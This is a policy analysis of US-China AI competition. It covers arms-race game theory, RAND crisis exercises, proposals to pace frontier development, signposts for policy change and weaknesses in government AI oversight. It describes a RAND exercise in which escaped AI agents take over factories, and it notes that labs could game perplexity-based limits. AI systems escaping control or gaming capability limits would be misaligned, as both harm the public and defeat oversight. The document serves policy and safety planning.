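Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, thinks uncertainty about who would win is a reason to cooperate. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that an advantage today does little to guarantee superiority later, since a war between AI-equipped powers might involve weapons and tactics nobody has thought of yet. A side that believed it was losing might also do something extreme.

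Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat is worth nothing, and a settlement that keeps both countries safe is worth 75 to each. A country should gamble on victory only if it is more than 75% sure of winning. Two rivals with roughly even chances should both settle. But if one becomes 90% sure, it will want to gamble, while the other will want a settlement even more and may threaten war to get one. Drexler accepts that one side's advantage might become clear at some point, so the argument for settling works best before then.

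Uncertainty about what a rival is doing makes the race riskier, because it produces the false alarms that make sabotage dangerous. Officials should want both governments to know a lot about each other's projects, but neither to be confident of winning.

Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite of Drexler in "Racing Toward Clarity", part of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND. Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the rivalry more stable. That might happen if the result showed both governments that AGI gives no decisive advantage. But if it showed that one of them was about to gain such an advantage, they would find out just when the rivalry was most dangerous.

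| Strategy | War | Accident or misuse | Loss of control | What it most depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Might deter a dash, but a false alarm could start a fight | Little effect | Might stop a rival's runaway project | Each side can see the other's progress |
| Rideout | Makes a first strike less useful | Limits the damage | Limits damage, but the system may be harder to switch off | Defences keep up with new threats |
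| Early settlement | Removes a motive for war | Reduces the pressure to hurry | Reduces the pressure to hurry | Neither side yet expects to win |

Rideout is the best of the three to start with because the United States can begin alone and loses little if the threat turns out to be small. An early settlement would do more good but needs Chinese agreement. Public threats of sabotage should come last, although both countries' cyber forces presumably already have plans for sabotage.

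### What officials did in simulated crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of how people might behave under this pressure. Participants act as the president's security officials in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and halfway through the session the news changes, usually for the worse.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a race scenario. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked for government support. Participants often wanted more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the labs sensitive or even classified data. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself leaned toward speeding up American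 development or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. In the game-theory model's terms, participants disagreed about the prize and the shared cost even though they had all received the same news.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about losing control of AI. Of the 50 participants, about a third were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that have escaped control and are taking over factories around the world.

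Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted Beijing's immediate help to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first few hours could have turned an accident into a war. Participants agreed on some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications.

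In a third scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of this scenario with 119 people, who gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

Girven says the series, which has taken more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, aims to prepare for crises rather than predict them. The exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, since RAND wrote the crises, or how often real leaders would choose war, since participants don't face the consequences. The mix of participants' backgrounds also varied, and in one run of the robot scenario, nine of the 12 were junior analysts.

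A bigger limitation is that everyone in these meetings plays an American, so the exercises can't test whether Beijing would believe a call from Washington about a rogue AI. A separate board game partly addresses this by including teams for several governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that companies in the game tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it in private, and that governments that thought they were losing sometimes turned to military action. The people playing China were still guessing how it would act, but the result fits Drexler's warning about the side that thinks it is behind.

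### Slowing down on purpose

The leaders of two American labs have proposed setting a pace for AI development. In his essays on pacing the frontier, Amodei wants American companies to spend part of their lead over China on safety, while export controls protect the rest. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

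Such an agreement needs a number that everyone can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a rule might bar labs from going below a certain perplexity until they had met the safety conditions. Perplexity is easy to measure, and it tends to fall smoothly as companies scale up the first stage of training.

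Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting ordinary web pages, so a lab that had reached its perplexity limit could keep improving its model that way. A lab could also make its model less confident in every prediction, which would raise its perplexity without changing its first choice of each token.

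Compute would be harder to fake, because outsiders can see large data centers. But a limit on training compute would also let some of the wrong models through. If Epoch AI's rough estimates are correct, a limit set between the amounts used to train GPT-5 and Grok 4 would have blocked Grok 4 and allowed GPT-5, the more capable of the two. Inspectors could instead measure how much AI research the company's agents complete without human help. This measure is the closest to what people fear but the hardest to check from outside. An agreement would probably need all three measures, plus tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking.

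Altman and Brockman's proposal has one clear advantage over a pause of fixed length because it gives companies a reason to work on safeguards. A lab that solves its safety problems quickly can move on quickly. But the proposal could fail if companies that want to proceed judge their own safeguards adequate. Someone who doesn't stand to gain has to make that judgment, and a voluntary agreement gives that person little power over a lab that disagrees.

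### Would China catch up?

NIPP (2026), a paper from a US defence think tank, predicts that rules agreed with Beijing would hurt the United States more than China. It argues that China has often enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid the obligations. A separate NIPP article argues that China knows it is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The article also objects that AI isn't a weapon that inspectors can count, and compares limits on AI to the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany evaded.

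If American labs stopped completely, China would probably need five to 11 months to catch up, depending on how much of its progress is its own. If they worked at half speed, and the part of Chinese progress that depends on them slowed equally, China would need about twice as long. But each month at half speed delays the frontier by only half a month, so the total delay would be the same.

The American lead therefore limits how long the United States can delay in total, and slowing down gradually doesn't raise that limit. The United States could take three months for extra testing before a dangerous step without asking Beijing for anything. Delays that added up to more than about five months would risk losing the lead unless China slowed down too. Better enforcement of export controls and action against distillation would lengthen the lead, and a 12-month lead would allow at least a year of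 delay.

Longer delays need an agreement, and NIPP is right that nobody should rely on Beijing's word. Inspectors can't count algorithms, but they can count chips and visit data centers, so the argument about counting is only partly right. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and devices that verify a chip's location, which researchers have begun to work out in detail. In the numerical example, inspectors needed only a 37.5% chance of catching cheating in time. China would have its own reasons to doubt American promises, so inspections would have to cover both countries, which American companies would strongly dislike.

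### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents can start with measures much smaller than a limit on AI. In 2025, China called for international cooperation on AI rules in a global action plan. In September 2026, after the May summit in Beijing, the White House took steps toward a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. On November 19, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on what BigGo Finance's headline calls "minimum guardrails" for AI.

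These steps vary widely in how much they commit anyone to. The Chinese action plan states what Beijing would like, and the September steps were progress toward a channel. The two leaders have agreed to the guardrails, but a guardrail changes behaviour only once both sides know which act it forbids and how they would detect a violation. None of these steps is yet a reason for officials in either country to assume that the other's labs will slow down.

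An incident channel could still be well worth setting up. It would not slow either country down, and it would help in the situation that divided participants in the robot exercise, when officials have hours to decide whether Beijing ordered an attack or nobody did. If phone calls cleared up half of the false alarms in the earlier example, the chance of at least one serious alarm in three years would fall from 71% to 46%.

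Hotlines fail when nobody answers, or when the person who answers has no authority to say anything. American and Chinese officials could test theirs by running a version of RAND's robot scenario together, with each country playing itself and communicating only through the real hotline.

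## Watching for evidence and changing the policy

A policy that suits the evidence of December 2026 may be wrong by the following summer. Officials can't reopen every question each month, but they can choose in advance a few *signposts*, observations that would show which future is coming about. Choosing them early matters because people can fit almost any AI news to what they already believe.

Academic benchmarks are poor signposts. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' Capitol meeting preferred to watch for AI abilities with strategic effects, such as automating research, working autonomously for long periods or contributing to military decisions.

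### Signposts for the three unknowns

The thresholds here are judgments. Each is meant to be far enough from the current value that noise alone won't trigger it, but close enough that real change could within a few years.

| Unknown | What to measure | Who can measure it | Reading that would matter | Policy to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far today's path leads | Share of four- to eight-hour research tasks that AI agents finish unaided | The labs, with METR checking | Above 80% by the end of 2027, or still below 50% | If high, bring forward crisis plans and protection of model weights. If low, put new money into adoption |
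| How far today's path leads | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Epoch AI and the labs | Falls twice as fast as before for a whole year | Tighten chip controls and press for talks on pacing |
| How far today's path leads | Results from world models and other systems that aren't language models | Research agencies and universities | Errors fall faster with compute than a language model's do, over two tenfold increases | Give the method a larger grant, and check whether chip controls would still work against it |
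| How easily rivals can copy | Months until a Chinese lab matches a named US advance on private tests | CAISI and its British counterpart | Under three months, or over 12, for three advances in a row | If short, spend less on secrecy and more on defences and exports. If long, guard weights more strictly |
| How easily rivals can copy | Chinese chip output | Commerce Department, intelligence agencies, Epoch AI | Huawei's yearly output passes 10% of Nvidia's, in computing power | Rely less on chip controls and more on controls on chipmaking machines |
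| Whether China is racing | State funding of frontier training | Intelligence agencies and CSET | Beijing pays for a giant training run or orders labs to pool their chips | Cut rentals and chip sales, and make talks on limits urgent |
| Whether China is racing | Whether Chinese labs still publish their best models | Anyone | Two leading labs keep their best models private for six months | None yet, but look harder for state funding |

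The table has a row for compute as well as one for research tasks because agents could do more of the research without speeding it up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, points out that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

The last row is the weakest, since a lab may stop publishing its models in order to charge for them. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China's open-weight strategy had already entered its "monetization phase".

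Whoever measures the gap between the two countries should keep using the same tests. CAISI gave a margin of error of 28 points each for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, or about 40 points for the gap between them. That is roughly three weeks of progress at the pace of the American frontier, whereas the choice of tests changed the estimated gap by six months. When a test becomes too easy, the tester should run the old and new versions side by side for a while to see how much of any change in the gap comes from the new test.

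### Changing a belief by the right amount

Suppose an official is 60% sure that Chinese labs can keep pace without access to American models. The United States then cuts off most of that access, and over the next year the gap widens. The official thinks a widening gap is 20% likely if the labs can keep pace and 70% likely if they can't. **These numbers are invented.** By Bayes' rule, the belief that they can keep pace should now be

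(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30%.

If the gap hadn't widened, the same rule would have raised the belief to 80%. So the official can work out before the year begins that the belief will end at either 30% or 80%. If the official would change the policy only when the belief fell below 20%, neither result could change it, and the official needs a more informative test.

The gap could also widen for reasons unrelated to access to American models. American labs might speed up because their agents have become better at research. The November 2026 rule on rented chips might start to have an effect in the same months. Chinese labs might be between releases, or might have stopped releasing their best work. Each of these possibilities makes a widening gap more likely even if Chinese labs don't need that access. If the official raises the two likelihoods to 50% and 80% to allow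 for these possibilities, the belief that Chinese labs can manage on their own falls only to 48%.

Some comparisons would help to separate the causes. Chinese models' scores on a fixed set of tests would show whether Chinese progress had slowed, regardless of American progress. If lost access to American models were the cause, labs that relied heavily on those models should slow down more than labs that didn't. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba had nearly 200 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, so if both slow down equally, a chip shortage is a more likely cause than lost access.

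Officials should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two indexes that test the same models in the same month provide little more evidence than one. If both show a widening gap, applying the rule a second time would lower the belief from 30% to 11%, more than the evidence justifies.

### How good the forecasts have been

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed.

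Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved much earlier in recent years. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, though the same researchers put the "full automation of labor", which sounds like a similar milestone, at 2116. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI, under a fairly undemanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

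Forecasts of nearer events can be scored, and they have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and found that both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress. Daniel Kokotajlo made the opposite error, and moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

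In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. An OpenAI system solved one the next year. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. The first group scores (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and the second scores (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49, where lower is better. One question is far too few to rank anybody, but scoring dozens of questions that resolve within two years would show whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments of this kind.

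The review excludes comparisons between countries by design, so it offers no guidance on forecasts of China's progress. An official could start building a record of such forecasts with little effort by asking, for example, whether any Chinese model will match Claude Fable 5.2 on a given private test by the end of June 2027.

### Who is watching

CAISI is the obvious agency to measure the gap, but in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Its director resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

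That same week, UK AISI and CAISI still published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, seven days after the model came out. Perhaps the June order covered only some reports, or nobody enforced it strictly. Because they worked so quickly, K3's overall score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than other models' scores.

By November, the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework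 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a model hacks is useful to hackers. But a comparison of American and Chinese scores reveals very little, and if it stays secret, outsiders can't find its mistakes. The center could publish the scores and keep the questions private.

The wider gaps were already clear in November 2025, when *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) described a government trying to catch up with a handful of companies. Labs share information voluntarily, and they will probably share less as the disadvantages of openness grow. The CNAS report called for CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risk, with enough money to do it. It also called for whistleblower protection and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements failed.

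In August 2026, another CNAS report still called for a "technically sophisticated" way to track what goes into AGI and the performance thresholds that matter. It also warned that AGI might emerge in a way that is neither discrete nor observable. In that case, no single signpost would show that AGI had arrived, and officials would have to judge from several that were all changing slowly.

Intelligence agencies are best placed to learn whether Beijing is racing, since an order to pool chips could be secret. CSET does the best public work on China's other technical paths. Since at least 2020, it has studied Chinese efforts to combine AI with brain science, and a 2022 study identified 30 Chinese institutions involved in advanced AI research. But occasional studies would miss a change that took only weeks.

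Independent evaluators such as METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research fill part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues find that these groups lack the resources to keep up with the frontier, and that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. Evaluators are also not always fully independent of AI companies. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model.

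The labs hold the most useful data, which show how much of their research AI does. Asking their staff isn't a good substitute. In a METR trial, experienced programmers believed that early-2025 AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

Annual reports are also too slow. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that same year. Sarma and colleagues would prefer something closer to a trading desk, where analysts continuously follow many imperfect indicators.

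### How hedges fail

Some hedges exist in name only. The Genesis Mission could look like one on a budget table, though it mostly applies AI to science. To check any supposed hedge, policymakers can ask the people running it to name a future in which it would do better than the main policy. If they can't, or if the money would have gone to the same place anyway, it isn't a hedge.

A hedge can also fail because the intelligence behind it is wrong. The missile gap, which Vagle compares to today's alarm about Chinese AI, is a well-known case of overestimating a rival. In 1958, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. The Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for a response, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs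 from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high.

The CIA had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. On September 20, 1949, it estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets had tested one three weeks before. General Groves, for one, had expected them to be short of good uranium ore, and few people in Washington knew how much Soviet spies had copied. An official who relies on China's shortage of chips should remember both errors. Radioactive dust corrected the bomb estimate in 1949, and photographs corrected the later estimate in 1961. For AI, the nearest equivalent to this physical evidence is counts of chips and data centers, but they don't show how good the algorithms are.

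The race framing can distort intelligence by overstating or understating China's capabilities. An agency that wants a bigger budget has reason to make China look strong, while a supporter of export controls has reason to make China's progress look copied. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that near-frontier performance is helping Chinese models spread through the American economy. Both findings can be true, but "much" is imprecise and could mean 30% or 80%.

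Warning signs include estimates that are repeatedly wrong in the same direction and dissenting views that are dropped from summaries. Agencies can guard against both problems by recording their forecasts as numbers, along with any dissents, and scoring the forecasts a year later. The pressure to skip these checks will be greatest in a crisis. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted aggressive responses that would have bypassed the government's usual processes.

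Spending may continue even when the intelligence improves. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap was in its own favour. There were other arguments for building them, but when supporters keep finding new reasons for a programme, it is often a sign that the programme will continue whatever the evidence shows. Another sign is a contract that makes stopping more expensive than finishing. Sarma and colleagues reasonably object that stop-start funding wastes money, because research programmes and skilled people take years to develop. The answer is probably to keep the total research budget steady while letting individual projects end.

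The last failure is that nobody acts when a trigger is met. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and years later Congress had to pay for its removal. Similarly, AI models have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and policy hardly changed.

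For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, but they want concrete triggers for rethinking a policy. One of their triggers is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46% for two- to four-hour tasks is numerically close to that threshold, but it covers only the work that researchers chose to hand over. With a trigger worded this loosely, policymakers would be arguing about definitions when they needed to make a decision.

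A better trigger would specify the exact measure, the official responsible, a deadline, and what happens if that official does nothing. It would also allow for false alarms. If each of the seven signposts in the table has a 5% chance of giving a false reading in any quarter, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reading that quarter is 30%. Waiting for a second reading would remove most false alarms but would take three months, which could be the whole American lead. So the response should depend on how easily the government can reverse it. The government can lower a limit on chip rentals after one reading and raise it again after the next, but it should wait for confirmation before merging the country's AI labs into a single project.
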